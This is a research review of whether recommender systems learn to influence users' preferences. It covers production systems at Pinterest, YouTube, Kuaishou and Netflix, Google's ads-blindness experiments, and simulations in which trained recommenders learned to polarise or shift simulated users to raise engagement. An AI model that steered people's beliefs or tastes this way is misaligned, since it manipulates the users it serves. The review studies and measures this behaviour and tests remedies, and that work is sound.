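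Some of this is surely discovery of interests people already had. A keen cook who is about to redecorate may have no history with wallpaper on Pinterest, but will be glad to see some. *ConAlign* (2026) describes a system at Kuaishou that tries to recover interests hidden by biased training data. The system raised daily users by 0.069% and a seven-day retention measure by 0.029%. The paper's explanation is that people already had these interests, but the usage figures would look much the same if the recommender had created them.

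Pinterest's reward favours discovery. It gives a bonus only if the user engages with the unfamiliar Pin when it appears, so it selects Pins that people are ready to like on sight. If someone warms to wallpaper only after seeing it ten times, the first nine showings bring no bonus. Once wallpaper is among the user's recorded interests, the bonus stops. According to Jiang and colleagues, making recommendations more varied in earlier experiments at Pinterest reduced clicks and saves by over 1%. The new reward raised saves on the home feed by 0.42%, as one would expect if it finds the unfamiliar Pins that suit each person.

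It is also influence, at least over what people do, since more of them now use Pinterest for several kinds of things. It is harder to establish whether they want different things. Pinterest could randomly assign some users to see wallpaper for weeks, then show it to similar users for the first time and compare the two groups' responses. If both groups responded equally, the interest was probably there already. If the users who had seen wallpaper for weeks responded more, they had either learned something about it or come to like it more.

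Pinterest's engineers saw signs in a statistical screen that deep engagement with varied subjects goes with retention, and they wrote a reward to encourage that engagement. This also matters for the argument about weak signals, because the company as a whole, rather than the ranking model, learned from a faint pattern across many users. The model learned only to predict an immediate reaction, with extra weight on some examples.

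### Predicting retention and causing it

A good predictor of retention may stop working once a company trains on it. One expert at the workshop gave the example of a platform where engagement after 7 days predicts engagement after 60. If the platform starts sending a notification every 7 days, 7-day engagement goes up, but 60-day engagement may not. Sigerson and colleagues also cite a 21-month advertising experiment at the music service Pandora, in which standard methods for estimating long-term effects from ordinary usage data were often wrong and sometimes gave an effect the wrong sign.

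Zhang and colleagues try to deal with this in product search at Taobao, the Chinese shopping platform. They train one model to predict a shopper's total spending over several days from the shopper's characteristics and a surrogate score. A second model produces the score and is trained so that raising it by a given percentage raises predicted spending as much as possible. In a 41-day test, sales were 0.36% higher than with a conventional surrogate. But the first model still learns from ordinary logs, so it captures cause and effect only to the extent that shoppers' recorded characteristics explain why some would have spent more anyway.

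Jiang and colleagues chose a narrower signal for another part of Pinterest. They credited a Pin when a user saved it and tapped on it again in their own collection within a week. This happens for about 9% of saves, so it is more common than some immediate actions, such as sharing. The team also counted cases where the user only scrolled past the saved Pin on the same day, which happens for about 26% of saves. They added a prediction of these revisits to the ranking model and tested it for two months on 24 million people. The measure of active users rose by 0.1%.

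The new ranking also changed what people saved. Saves rose most in subjects with high predicted rates of saving and revisiting, such as beauty, architecture and entertainment, and fell in subjects with low predicted rates, such as finance and health. This happened because the revisit signal favours some subjects over others. Nobody at Pinterest had set out to make people save fewer Pins about health, and the system didn't have to learn anything about how to change a person.

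### Reinforcement learning at YouTube and Kuaishou

Pinterest's engineers chose the signals and then used supervised learning, in which a model learns to predict labels. Reinforcement learning can instead reward a recommendation directly for what happens afterwards.

The best-known early example comes from YouTube. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes a recommender trained with REINFORCE, an algorithm that makes an action more likely in proportion to the reward that follows it. The "long term" reward covered user activity over the next 4 to 10 hours. That is much longer than the time to the next click, but too short to capture much of a change in taste that takes weeks.

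The system learned from logs that older recommenders had produced, so without a correction it would have given too much credit to videos those recommenders showed often. Chen and colleagues gave an example more weight if the new system was more likely than the old ones to choose that video. They left out the same correction for later recommendations because including it would have made the estimates extremely noisy. The system therefore credited a video with what people watched next under the old recommenders, and it would have had trouble learning a plan that produces results only after several unusual recommendations in a row.

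The largest improvement in live tests, a 0.85% increase in viewing time, came from adjusting the algorithm to account for YouTube showing many videos at once. Both versions in that test had the same reward, so the result doesn't show that a longer horizon helped. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the gains from successive tests can't be added together, because each new version became the baseline for the next. The system was also just one of many that proposed candidates to a separate model, which did the final ranking.

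Kuaishou went further and trained its recommender on return visits themselves. In Cai and colleagues' system, existing models predict eight reactions to each video, such as a long view, a like or a follow. A reinforcement learner weights these predictions for each user at each moment, and the app shows the six videos with the highest weighted totals. When the user returns, the learner receives a penalty that grows with the length of the absence. Later absences count too, each 0.95 times as much as the one before, which gives a horizon of roughly 20 sessions.

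The team reduces the noise in several ways. It divides the length of each absence by the length it would have predicted, trains separate policies for frequent and occasional users, and adds watch time and other immediate reactions as a second reward.

The control group's system searched for good ranking weights by trial and error. After about 100 days, users with the new system opened the app 0.45% more often, and there were 0.2% more daily users. Next-day retention was 0.053% higher and seven-day retention 0.063% higher. These gains grew slowly until day 80 and then rose sharply until day 100. Slow growth is normal, since the workshop's experts estimated that a change in ranking takes about a month to reach half its final effect on daily users, but at that rate about 84% of the effect should have appeared by day 80. The late jump probably has another cause, such as further training of the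 model or a change in the season.

To isolate the value of a longer horizon, Cai and colleagues compared two simplified versions in a simulator built from user logs. Next-day retention was 59.6% when the learner counted only the next absence and 60.1% when it also counted later ones.

Of the systems in production, this one comes closest to supporting the argument from recommenders, because it trains on a delayed, noisy outcome and improves that outcome for real users. But it acts through only eight weights. It might learn that occasional users return sooner when the feed favours videos they will watch to the end, though it has no direct way to single out a video for its effect on people's tastes. Kuaishou has since applied reinforcement learning to the ties between users and individual authors, in the system that Li, Gao and colleagues tested.

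### How far ahead current systems look

The newest systems mostly use surrogates. *GenRec* (Li, Houthooft and colleagues, 2026) describes how Netflix turned a language model into a recommender. Separate reward models estimate how strongly each kind of engagement is associated with long-term outcomes, such as returning to the service or exploring more of the catalogue. Examples with higher estimates get more weight in training. Reinforcement learning performed even better in early trials, but the team postponed it because of the cost of training.

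Netflix tested the system on about 10% of its traffic for four weeks, and its core metric rose by 0.006%. An effect that small is detectable only if the metric varies very little between users, as subscription retention would if nearly everyone stayed subscribed. The test compared the whole new system with the old one, so it doesn't show how much the long-term rewards contributed.

| System | What training rewards | How far ahead it looks | Result of live test |
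|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube, Chen and colleagues | Activity after a recommendation | 4 to 10 hours | Viewing time +0.85% |
| Kuaishou, Cai and colleagues | Short absences | About 20 sessions | Daily users +0.2% |
| Pinterest, Jiang and colleagues | Revisits to saved Pins | Up to a week | Active users +0.1% |
| Pinterest, Wang and colleagues | Later saves and other actions | The rest of the day | Weekly users +0.1% |
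| Netflix, Li, Houthooft and colleagues | Engagement that predicts long-term use | Indirectly, through reward models | Core metric +0.006% |
| Taobao search, Zhang and colleagues | Estimated effect on spending | Several days | Sales +0.36% |

The gains reported for other recent deployments are similar in size. Taobao's video feed added predictions of long-term value to its ranking model, and a three-day retention measure rose by 0.21%, according to *A Long-term Value Prediction Framework In Video Ranking* (2026). The Kuaishou system in *SWIM* chooses among about 70 possible lists of videos and learns from how the whole session goes. It raised a seven-day retention measure by 0.048%, with a confidence interval from 0.01% to 0.09%.

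Nobody has published a count of how many recommendations come from myopic systems, but engineers' accounts suggest that most do. Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues write in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) that the models that pick candidates typically learn to predict the next item. *RecoMind* (2025) describes reinforcement learning in very large recommenders as scarce, partly because rebuilding a working system is costly and risky. Jiang and colleagues knew of no reinforcement learning at Pinterest's scale that optimized for revisits days later.

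Recommenders trained with reinforcement learning don't always optimize for long-term results. Kuaishou's *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes tests in which the only reward was a measure of how much of a video people view. Matveev and colleagues argue that OneRec and a similar system, OxygenREC, learn to agree with an existing ranking model rather than to improve long-term results. Their own system looks roughly ten songs ahead in a music feed, but they have tested it only on recorded data.

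Long-term outcomes have a wider effect by influencing which version of a product a company chooses. Sigerson and colleagues estimate that platforms with over 10 million monthly users run between 10,000 and more than 100,000 experiments a year, typically lasting from three days to three months. The experts thought that the early effect on a metric usually points in the same direction as the later one. At Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months in 95% of 200 tests.

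The exceptions often involve content quality. Facebook switched off some of its penalties for low-quality posts, including clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and exceeded that of the comparison group. In both cases, a company that decided after a few weeks would have favoured the more sensational feed.

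## What simulated recommenders learn when users can change

Clicks, watch time and retention can rise because a recommender has found what its users like or because it has changed what they like. Outsiders can rarely check which has happened, because almost all popular platforms keep their recommenders secret. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* adds that companies have perverse incentives in demonstrating manipulation by their own products. Many researchers therefore work with simulated users, whose preferences they can read directly at every step.

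Researchers write rules for how simulated users choose items and how the items they see change what they want. They then train an ordinary algorithm on the users' responses, without giving it the rules, and check whether it learns to exploit those rules. Three papers have done this with different kinds of training, and all three found that the algorithm can learn to do so.

### A myopic learner inside an outer loop

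Krueger and colleagues began with a game far simpler than any recommender. It has only two moves, so if a system fails to pursue an incentive in it, the difficulty of the task is unlikely to be the reason. They call the game a unit test, after the small checks programmers run on a single piece of software.

The game is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. In each round the agent cooperates or defects, and its score depends on that move and the one before it.

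| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the agent's reward by half a point in the current round and raises it by a full point in the next, regardless of what the agent did last time. An agent averages 0 points per round if it always cooperates and −0.5 if it always defects. Cooperation represents influencing a user because it gives up some reward now to increase later rewards.

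The agent's policy is a single number that sets its probability of defecting. Krueger and colleagues trained it with REINFORCE, the algorithm behind the YouTube recommender described earlier, rewarding it only for points from the current round. An agent trained this way should learn to defect, and it passes the test if it does. Without an outer loop, the agents almost always passed.

The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training, which trains many agents in parallel. After a set number of rounds, called the interval, it ranks the agents by their score in the latest round and overwrites the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. It also randomly changes settings such as the learning rate, and then ordinary training resumes.

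The two loops favor opposite behavior. REINFORCE compares moves within a round, where cooperating always lowers the score by half a point. The outer loop compares whole agents, and an agent that often cooperates has usually cooperated in the previous round too. An agent that cooperates with probability *c* has an average score of *c*/2 − 1/2, which is −0.05 if it cooperates 90% of the time and −0.45 if it cooperates 10% of the time. The outer loop therefore tends to keep the more cooperative agent, even though the scoring is the same as before.

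Krueger and colleagues tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 agents. Larger populations failed the test more often, because they are more likely to contain an unusually cooperative agent for the outer loop to copy. Shorter intervals also raised the failure rate, because they give the outer loop more chances to act.

Agents sometimes failed even with an interval of one round, when the outer loop's time horizon is no longer than the agents'. An example adapted from the paper shows how. Suppose five agents always cooperate, and one switches to defecting. It scores 0.5 in that round because it cooperated in the previous one, so the outer loop copies it over another agent, which also scores 0.5 once. After that, both defectors score −0.5 because they also defected in the previous round, while the cooperators score 0. Within a few rounds, the outer loop replaces both defectors with cooperators.

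Two further experiments tested possible causes separately. In the first, the outer loop maximised total reward over the interval, using REINFORCE instead of copying, and agents failed only if the interval was longer than one round. So a longer horizon is enough to cause failure. The second had no outer loop and used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the reward for each move, and again counted only the current round. Because the learner usually repeated the move with the highest estimate, its estimates came mostly from defection after defection, with a reward of −0.5, and cooperation after cooperation, with a reward of 0. In 10 of 30 runs, it went on cooperating most of the time.

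This second route worked only when the researchers gave the learner an initial record of defecting going badly and started the game as if the learner had just cooperated. Without this setup, it always defected. A feed could still make a similar error, because it also mostly records how an item does with people who already like that kind of item.

A second unit test gave similar results in a prediction task. The learner had to predict two random quantities, and the best guess for both was always zero. Guessing more than 0.5 for one of them made the other easier to predict in the next round. Ordinary training led the learner to guess zero, while population-based training often led it to guess above 0.5. The test is a simple version of Russell's worry that a system will make people more predictable.

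Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy called context swapping, in which they ran as many copies of the game as there were agents and moved every agent to a different copy after each round. The extra point from cooperating then went to the next agent to arrive instead of to the one that cooperated. This cut cooperation to nearly the level seen without an outer loop. The main exception was a population of 10 with an interval of one round, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. The equivalent for a feed would be to pass each user from one version of the recommender to another, so that no version benefits from the changes it causes in that user.

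### The simulated news site

The same researchers then built a crude model of a news site, with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrives, and the recommender puts the type of article it predicts the user will click on at the top of the page. Users of the same type then become more or less likely to visit again, depending on how much they like the top article. This represents readers choosing outlets that suit them. Their interest in that type of article also rises a little, whichever type it is. This is based on evidence that people find a claim more believable if they have seen it before.

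The recommender was a small neural network trained to predict clicks. Krueger and colleagues ran 20 such networks side by side, each with its own copy of the users. They compared runs with and without an outer loop that copied the most accurate networks every ten steps. With the outer loop, accuracy rose faster, the mix of users and their interests changed faster, and interests changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user typically made up almost the whole audience.

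More accurate recommenders might change users more for incidental reasons, so the researchers also compared equally accurate networks. The outer loop was associated with larger changes in users above 60% accuracy and smaller changes below it. The researchers infer that only fairly strong recommenders can detect the incentive to change users.

Context swapping, which had worked in the unit tests, did not significantly affect how users changed under population-based training. Krueger and colleagues think it doesn't suit this environment because the copies of the site become different over time, so the best recommendations in one copy may be wrong in another.

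The experiment supports the conclusion that the outer loop made change among users faster and larger, which is narrower than the claim that a recommender learned to change minds. Users in this model change "by construction", as the paper notes, with or without the outer loop. Much of the change was also in who visited the site rather than in anyone's preferences. The results held only if the mix of users changed faster than individual interests did, and if the site started with roughly equal numbers of each type of user.

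Population-based training is also a stronger outer loop than most companies have. It copies the networks' learned parameters directly, many times in one training run, whereas Pinterest's engineers mostly choose rewards and weights and then retrain the model. A company that kept training from the winner of each A/B test would be closer to the simulation.

### Polarising a user in 30 recommendations

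Krueger and colleagues used learners that were supposed to ignore the future. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023; first released in 2021) studies a recommender with an explicit reason to plan. The recommender shows a user 30 political posts, one at a time, and earns one point for each click. Its discount factor is 0.999, so future points count almost as much as present ones.

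Each post is left-wing, centrist or right-wing, and each simulated user has a probability of clicking on each kind. The "strong left" user clicks on 40% of left-wing posts and 10% of the others. The "moderate left" user clicks on 30% of left-wing, 25% of centrist and 10% of right-wing posts. Two right-wing users have the same probabilities with left and right swapped. A centrist user clicks on 40% of centrist posts and 20% of the others.

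The users change by one rule. When a left-wing user sees a right-wing post, their probability of clicking on left-wing posts is multiplied by a random factor between 1.01 and 1.10, up to a ceiling of 75%. Right-wing users who see left-wing posts become more likely to click on right-wing posts in the same way. Kasirzadeh and Evans based the rule on research in which content from the opposing side made people more polarised, though they call their version a significant simplification.

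The incentive follows from these numbers. Showing the strong-left user a right-wing post instead of a left-wing one loses 0.3 clicks on average. It also raises the chance of a click on every later left-wing post from 40% to about 42.2%, so 14 more left-wing posts make up the loss. If the system started with accurate information about the user's politics, it would get 12 clicks from 30 posts by showing only left-wing ones, and about 14.8 by showing 11 right-wing posts first and then 19 left-wing ones.

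The recommender doesn't know the user's politics at the start. It records how many posts of each kind it has shown and how many the user clicked on, which gives about 1.9 million possible records. The researchers trained it with Q-learning, picking one of the five users at random for each run, then tested the trained recommender in 10,000 runs per user.

With left-wing users, the system spent roughly the first quarter of the run on centrist and left-wing posts, which revealed the users' politics. In the second quarter it showed them mostly right-wing posts, although they clicked on few of them. In the second half it showed mostly left-wing posts, which they were now more likely to click on. It did the reverse with right-wing users. The centrist user's preferences never change in this model, and the system did not use a polarising strategy on that user. The system went through the same three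 phases with users it had not been trained on, including an "extremely left" user who clicked on half of left-wing posts and 5% of the others.

The simulated recommender showed right-wing posts at the point in the run when they would lead to more clicks later, even though other posts were more likely to get the next click. This is better evidence of learned influence than a feed that changes people only as a side effect of showing popular posts.

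The system gained little from this strategy. Kasirzadeh and Evans found that a simple baseline earned similar rewards by recommending ten posts at random and then showing only the kind that had received the most clicks per post. One reason is that the baseline also polarised people by accident, since about three of its ten random posts came from the opposing side. Three such posts raise the strong-left user's click rate on left-wing posts from 40% to about 47%.

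Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training produced the polarising strategy every time they repeated it, even though a less manipulative one performed about as well. The result is also mildly reassuring, because a company would have lost little by using the simpler system, even in a world where influence works quickly and reliably.

Kasirzadeh and Evans used the basic form of Q-learning, which stores a separate estimate for every situation, because it provably converges on the best strategy given enough training. Large platforms would need a version with neural networks, which has no such guarantee. The experiment therefore comes close to calculating the best strategy for this set of rules, but it is weaker evidence about whether a realistic system would find that strategy.

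The paper goes further in its conclusion, arguing that a commercially viable recommender built entirely on reinforcement learning will almost unavoidably be able to learn to influence its users, because it has to be rewarded for user behaviour and plan for how its recommendations affect later behaviour. This is a good argument that the incentive will be present, but it doesn't account for how large the effect is or how much noise hides it. Kuaishou's retention system, for example, meets both conditions but can act only by adjusting eight ranking weights.

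### Comparing horizons and penalising shifts

In a 2022 paper, Carroll, Russell and colleagues use the same simulated users and algorithm throughout but vary how far ahead the system looks. They represent preferences and items as directions on a circle. Engagement with an item is the cosine of the angle between the user's preference and the item, so it is 1 for a perfect match, 0 at a right angle and −1 for an item in the opposite direction.

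Users pick from the feed at random, but favour items close to their preferences. How consistently they do this depends on where their preferences lie, with a low peak at 80° and a high peak at 270°. With an evenly mixed feed, the paper's settings imply average engagement of about 0.45 per choice for a user at 80° and 0.86 for one at 270°. These settings build in Russell's idea that predictable users are more valuable to the system.

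All users start with preferences near 130°. At each step, they expect future feeds to resemble the most common items in the current one, and they tend to adopt preferences that such a feed would satisfy. Carroll and colleagues adapted this rule from an economic theory in which people partly choose their own preferences. The rule gives 90% of the weight to a user's current preferences, so users resist change but still drift towards preferences that are easier to satisfy.

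With a random feed, most users drifted towards the nearer peak at 80°. A recommender trained with a long horizon drove them to the other peak, where engagement is higher. A myopic recommender, trained with the same algorithm but rewarded only for the current step, also pushed users towards that peak, but much less strongly. Even a feed that serves users' present tastes affects what they expect to see, and the simulated users adapt to their expectations.

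Carroll and colleagues use "safe shifts", changes in preferences that a designer is willing to trust, to measure how far a system has moved people. In one safe shift, preferences don't change at all. In the other, they change as they would have under a random feed, which stands in for having no recommender. The researchers calculate how much engagement the items a user actually chose would have earned from the same person with the safe preferences. The score will be low if the items suit only the preferences the user developed under the system.

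They also trained systems on a penalised objective, which adds these two scores to ordinary engagement with equal weight. The table gives total engagement per run, judged by each set of preferences.

| System | Preferences at the time | Initial preferences | Preferences under a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
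| Long horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon system got 31% more engagement than the myopic one. The items it recommended were worth nothing on average when judged by users' initial tastes. The gap between the first two columns is 7.57 for the long-horizon system and 3.72 for the myopic one, so by this measure myopic training had about half the effect of long-horizon training.

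The penalty worked, but it cut engagement by 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28, which is lower than even the ordinary myopic system achieved. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, but platforms that publish a 0.1% rise in active users as a success are unlikely to accept it voluntarily. The loss in a real feed could be quite different, since influencing users raised engagement unusually much in the simulation.

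A real platform can't read its users' preferences, so the researchers also tested whether it could estimate them. They trained a neural network on 7,500 simulated histories of what users saw and chose, and used it to predict how preferences would change under a new recommender. Its estimates correctly ranked the penalised system above the unpenalised one, but they were much too high for the long-horizon recommender, which did the most harm. The network estimated that system's score at 1.28 by initial preferences, when the true figure was −0.08, and at 2.05 by the random-feed standard, when the true figure was −1.09.

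Real logs would probably give worse estimates because they lack the large amount of random variation in the simulated feeds. The method also assumes that the platform knows how preferences turn into choices. The network's predictions were still fairly good when the researchers gave it a somewhat wrong version of that rule, but they got worse as the error grew.

Neither safe shift is a good definition of what users should want. A system that tried only to satisfy people's initial preferences would try to keep them from changing, which Carroll and colleagues say they don't want. Krueger and colleagues similarly distinguish removing a system's incentive to change people from giving it an incentive to keep them the same. The first is often better because people should be free to change their minds when they meet good arguments.

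*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting how much a system can change a user's preferences, instead of penalizing the change. It compares the user's preferences under the system with those under a baseline system, and sets a maximum for the change in any one step and another for the total over a period. Under a penalty, a system can still influence users more if the extra engagement outweighs the penalty, but no amount of engagement justifies exceeding a limit. If each recommendation has a tiny effect, the system would rarely reach the limit on single steps, so nearly all the protection would come from the limit on the total.

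### What the designers built in

An obvious objection is that these researchers found influence to be rewarded in simulations they had built to reward it. Carroll and colleagues accept much of this. They say they chose a setup in which a reinforcement learner would act on its incentive to manipulate preferences, and that not all real settings will have this property.

The objection is correct about how much users change, because the researchers set that in each model. It is weaker against comparisons between systems in the same simulated world. Users follow the same rules with and without the outer loop in Krueger and colleagues' model, and under both horizons in Carroll and colleagues', so the differences in outcome come from the training. Kasirzadeh and Evans's system learned from clicks alone to profile users, polarise them and then satisfy them, though nobody had programmed it to polarise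 them.

The models therefore show that a system can learn to influence people without being designed to manipulate them or having any understanding of them. An ordinary algorithm and an ordinary reward are enough if influence increases the reward within the horizon and the system has enough experience. In Krueger and colleagues' terms, training can reveal an incentive that is present, and simple systems will then pursue it. A myopic objective gives only partial protection, because an outer loop or a misleading correlation can restore the incentive.

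The same incentive can also lead to influence that users would welcome. In Mladenov and colleagues' model of "chocolate" and "kale", the best strategy is to recommend kale while a user's satisfaction is low and chocolate once it is high. Like the polarising recommender, the system gives up some engagement now to get more later, but it does so by recommending better content. Whether a long horizon harms users depends on which changes in users increase later engagement, and the modellers chose those in this model too.

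The simulated users also can't notice that a feed is changing them and object. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) mathematically models opinion drift among users who respond by clicking less. This limits how far their opinions move in the long run, although some users eventually stop clicking. Users who care about keeping their original opinions do better by clicking less than by continuing to click at the same rate. A platform would lose engagement by trying to shift these users' opinions, which weakens or even reverses its incentive to do so.

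Some newer simulations replace the hand-written rules with language models that play the users. *SimUSER* (2025) had 50 of these simulated users browse a film service that recommended only action and horror. The users began to rate those genres higher, particularly after viewing more than 20 pages, and tended to give lower ratings to very different genres. No researcher had to specify how much each film would change a user's tastes. But a language model may be reproducing descriptions of human behavior in its training data, and the paper calls for further validation on other data.

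### When the effect is much smaller

The size of the effect matters most for the argument about weak signals, and the effects in these models are large. In the unit test, cooperating loses half a point and gains a full point one round later. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, one opposing post raises the strong-left user's later click rate by 2.2 percentage points. The hypothetical item B described earlier raised the click rate by 0.01 percentage points, 220 times less.

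If an opposing post in that simulation had an effect as small as item B's, showing it would still lose 0.3 clicks, and the system would need 3,000 further recommendations to recover them. With only 30 posts in a run, polarising the user would lose more clicks than it gained. Longer runs wouldn't help at the paper's discount factor of 0.999, because the later gains would add up to only about 0.1 clicks however long the user stayed. A system trained on perfect data would therefore learn not to try to change this user's politics.

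Someone who watches TikTok for an hour a day gets through 3,000 recommended videos in about nine days. Influence of this size could therefore increase a system's total reward over a month, but only if its training counts rewards that far ahead. Most of the systems that engineers have described count rewards only hours or days ahead, or use surrogates for long-term rewards.

Noise would be another obstacle. Under the sample-size rule, a test needs about 8,000 users per group to detect the effect of one opposing post on a single later left-wing post in the original simulation. With the smaller effect, it needs 384 million users per group. To overcome noise, Mladenov and colleagues made their learner repeat each choice. They also tried penalizing it for switching between chocolate and kale, but this helped less, and setting the penalty too high worked worse than having none.

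A simulation also lets the recommender start over with the same users. Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender trained on the same five simulated users in every run, each reset to their original politics, and could try a different sequence of posts each time. A real platform has many more users, but it can't return any of them to how they were before it showed them anything.

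## How Google measured and used slow changes in ad clicking

A platform can measure how it changes its users by giving similar groups different experiences for several months and then comparing how they respond to the same page. Google did this with the ads on its search results. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang describe how Google's Search Ads group detected slow changes in how readily people clicked on ads, and then altered the ad system to account for them.

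*Ads blindness* is a fall in people's readiness to click on ads or otherwise interact with them, and *ads sightedness* is a rise. The full paper, *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015), attributes both to the quality of the ads people had seen or clicked on before, meaning the relevance of the ads and the quality of the pages they linked to. Someone who has clicked on several useless ads may ignore the next one even if it is useful.

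Users may develop ads blindness because they learn more about the ads rather than because what they want changes. Both kinds of change develop slowly and show up only in later behaviour, so a company has the same trouble detecting either one.

### Separating a change in users from a change in the page

Suppose Google tests a page with more ads against its usual page. The two groups of users will click at different rates from the first day because they see different pages. If the extra ads also make people slowly lose interest in ads, that change comes on top of the immediate difference and is often much smaller. The immediate difference also varies with the season and with other updates to the system. Hohnhold and colleagues found it basically impossible to correct for this variation with a statistical model, so they changed the design of the experiment.

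The table gives made-up figures for the chance that a user clicks on an ad.

| What the user has seen for three months | Sees version A today | Sees version B today |
|---|---|---|
| Version A | 5.00% | 4.00% |
| Version B | 4.85% | 3.88% |

An ordinary A/B test compares 5.00% with 3.88%. Of that 1.12-point gap, 1 point is the immediate effect of the page and only 0.12 points come from the change in users. If the immediate effect grew by 0.1 points over Christmas, that growth would look much like the change the researchers were trying to find. Comparing two figures in the same column avoids this problem because both groups see the same page.

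Google's first design measures the left-hand column:

1. Both groups see version A. They should click at the same rate, which checks that the random assignment worked.
2. For up to several months, one group sees version A and the other sees version B.
3. Both groups see version A again, in what the researchers call a post-period. Any difference that remains comes from what the groups saw earlier.

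In the example, the post-period would show 4.85% against 5.00%, a relative fall of 3%. But the researchers get no results until the treatment has ended, and the difference should fade during the post-period as people get used to version A again.

The second design measures the right-hand column while the test is still running. Google identified users by cookies, the small files that a website stores in a browser. One group of cookies saw version B every day. Each day, the researchers drew a new second group from a large pool of cookies that almost always saw version A, and showed it version B for that day only. Both groups saw the same page on any given day, but only the first was used to it. In the example, this gives 3.88% for the first group and 4.00% for the second, again a fall of 3%. The researchers can also measure the gap from week to week as it grows.

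By the sample-size rule, detecting that 0.12-point gap would take about 430,000 page views per group if the views were independent. Google search gets enough traffic to collect that many very quickly.

Cookies are an imperfect way to follow people, since many users delete them and those who don't may be unusual. Hohnhold and colleagues reply that ad quality predicted the measured changes, and that there is no obvious reason why it would if the changes were just a quirk of long-lived cookies. They also ran negative controls, which look for an effect where there should be none, and checked that larger changes to the ads had larger effects.

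This is a good answer to the worry about a technical fault, but it doesn't rule out survivorship bias. The measurements are population averages, so if poor ads drove away some of the people who used to click, the average would fall, and ad quality would predict that fall too.

### The learning curve

Hohnhold and colleagues followed ten changes to the system that altered the number of ads or the way Google ranked them. In each group, people's average readiness to click moved towards a new level, quickly at first and then more slowly. Exponential curves fitted this movement reasonably well. A curve of this kind has the form

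change after *t* days = *L*(1 − e^(−*kt*)),

where *L* is the eventual change and *k* is the rate at which users approach it. The researchers used the same *k* for all ten groups. This is convenient, because once *k* is known, a partly completed change is enough to estimate the final one.

The curve matters to a business because a short test can favour a change that eventually lowers revenue. Suppose a page with more ads earns 5% more at first but eventually lowers people's readiness to click by 8%, with half of that fall coming in the first 60 days. On day 14 the new page still earns 3.7% more than the old one, so a two-week test would favour it. It starts to earn less than the old page around day 78, and in the end it earns 3.4% less. A company that relied on short tests would keep adding ads, and no single test would show why revenue later disappointed.

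### What Google did with the results

Studies this long are too slow and expensive for everyday decisions, so the team built a model that predicts the long-term change in users from short-test measures, mainly of ad quality. It then used the predictions in the overall score Google uses to judge ad experiments. The predictions are a surrogate reward, like the one Pinterest later used for retention, but Google had measured the long-term effect in randomised experiments, while Pinterest inferred it from ordinary usage.

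Google also changed the auction that decides which ads appear and in what order. From 2011, the ranking function included the long-term effect of showing a given ad and gave more weight to whether users were satisfied after clicking. As a hypothetical example, suppose one ad earns Google an average of 6 cents each time it appears and another earns 5.5 cents. If the first ad leads to a poor page and reduces later clicks enough to cost Google 1 cent per appearance, the second ad should win.

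Nobody could measure that cent for one ad and one person. Google could estimate it only because it had measured how ad quality affected large groups over months, and the auction could then apply the estimate to every search. In this respect the case supports the argument from recommenders, because an effect far too small to observe in a single interaction came to influence individual ranking decisions.

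The other main change was on smartphones, where the long-term effects were strong. Over two years Google cut the ads on its mobile search pages by about half, and Hohnhold and colleagues report that this was good for both users and the business. They conclude that "more ads equals more money" can look right in a short test and still be wrong.

### A great deal of traffic and very few examples

The model that predicted long-term effects had few data points to train on. Each study usually lasted about three months and produced only one, which paired a change to the system with its eventual effect on users. Hohnhold and colleagues remark that it was odd to have "extremely small data" at Google. Several studies had also tested similar changes, so the data contained even less independent information than the number of studies suggests. A model can appear to predict a new study well when its training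 data includes a nearly identical one. The team chose simple models that people could interpret, partly to reduce this risk.

More users would have made each data point more precise but would not have added more data points. A neural network could not have learned much from so few examples, but the researchers could because they already suspected that bad ads put people off.

The shortage came partly from the design, in which a whole group experienced the same change for months. A system that varied the ads at random for each user could in principle estimate the effects of many features from the same people. But each person would then see a mixture of good and bad ads, so the differences between users would be smaller and harder to detect.

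People thought of ads blindness, designed the experiments, chose the measures of quality and rewrote the ranking function. The auction algorithm did not learn by itself that it could change users. PPC Land's *Google research shows ad auction model shift from CPC to user lifetime* describes later research in which the algorithm would do more of this work. The research treats the auction as a Markov decision process, a mathematical description of a series of choices in which each choice affects the circumstances of the next. Here, the circumstances are a user's current tendency to click, which the ads on the page can raise or lower. Advertisers in the model bid for one auction at a time, while the platform plans ahead. But the model assumes that the platform can estimate or learn how different combinations of ads affect later clicking, which Google needed three months per study to measure.

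In this case, the longer horizon favoured better ads, because Google earns more when people expect its ads to be worth a click, and showing good ads reliably creates that expectation. The result may not hold for products that earn more by changing users in some other way. Even for search ads, the model left out changes to the user interface, whose long-term effects the team found much harder to model.

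### Longer tests at Pandora and LinkedIn

Three months can be too short. The 21-month Pandora experiment mentioned earlier ran from June 2014 to April 2016 with almost 35 million listeners (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024, *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*). Nine groups, each with 1% of listeners, heard a different combination of three, four or six interruptions an hour and an average of one, one and a half or two ads per interruption. Every listener stayed in the same group throughout.

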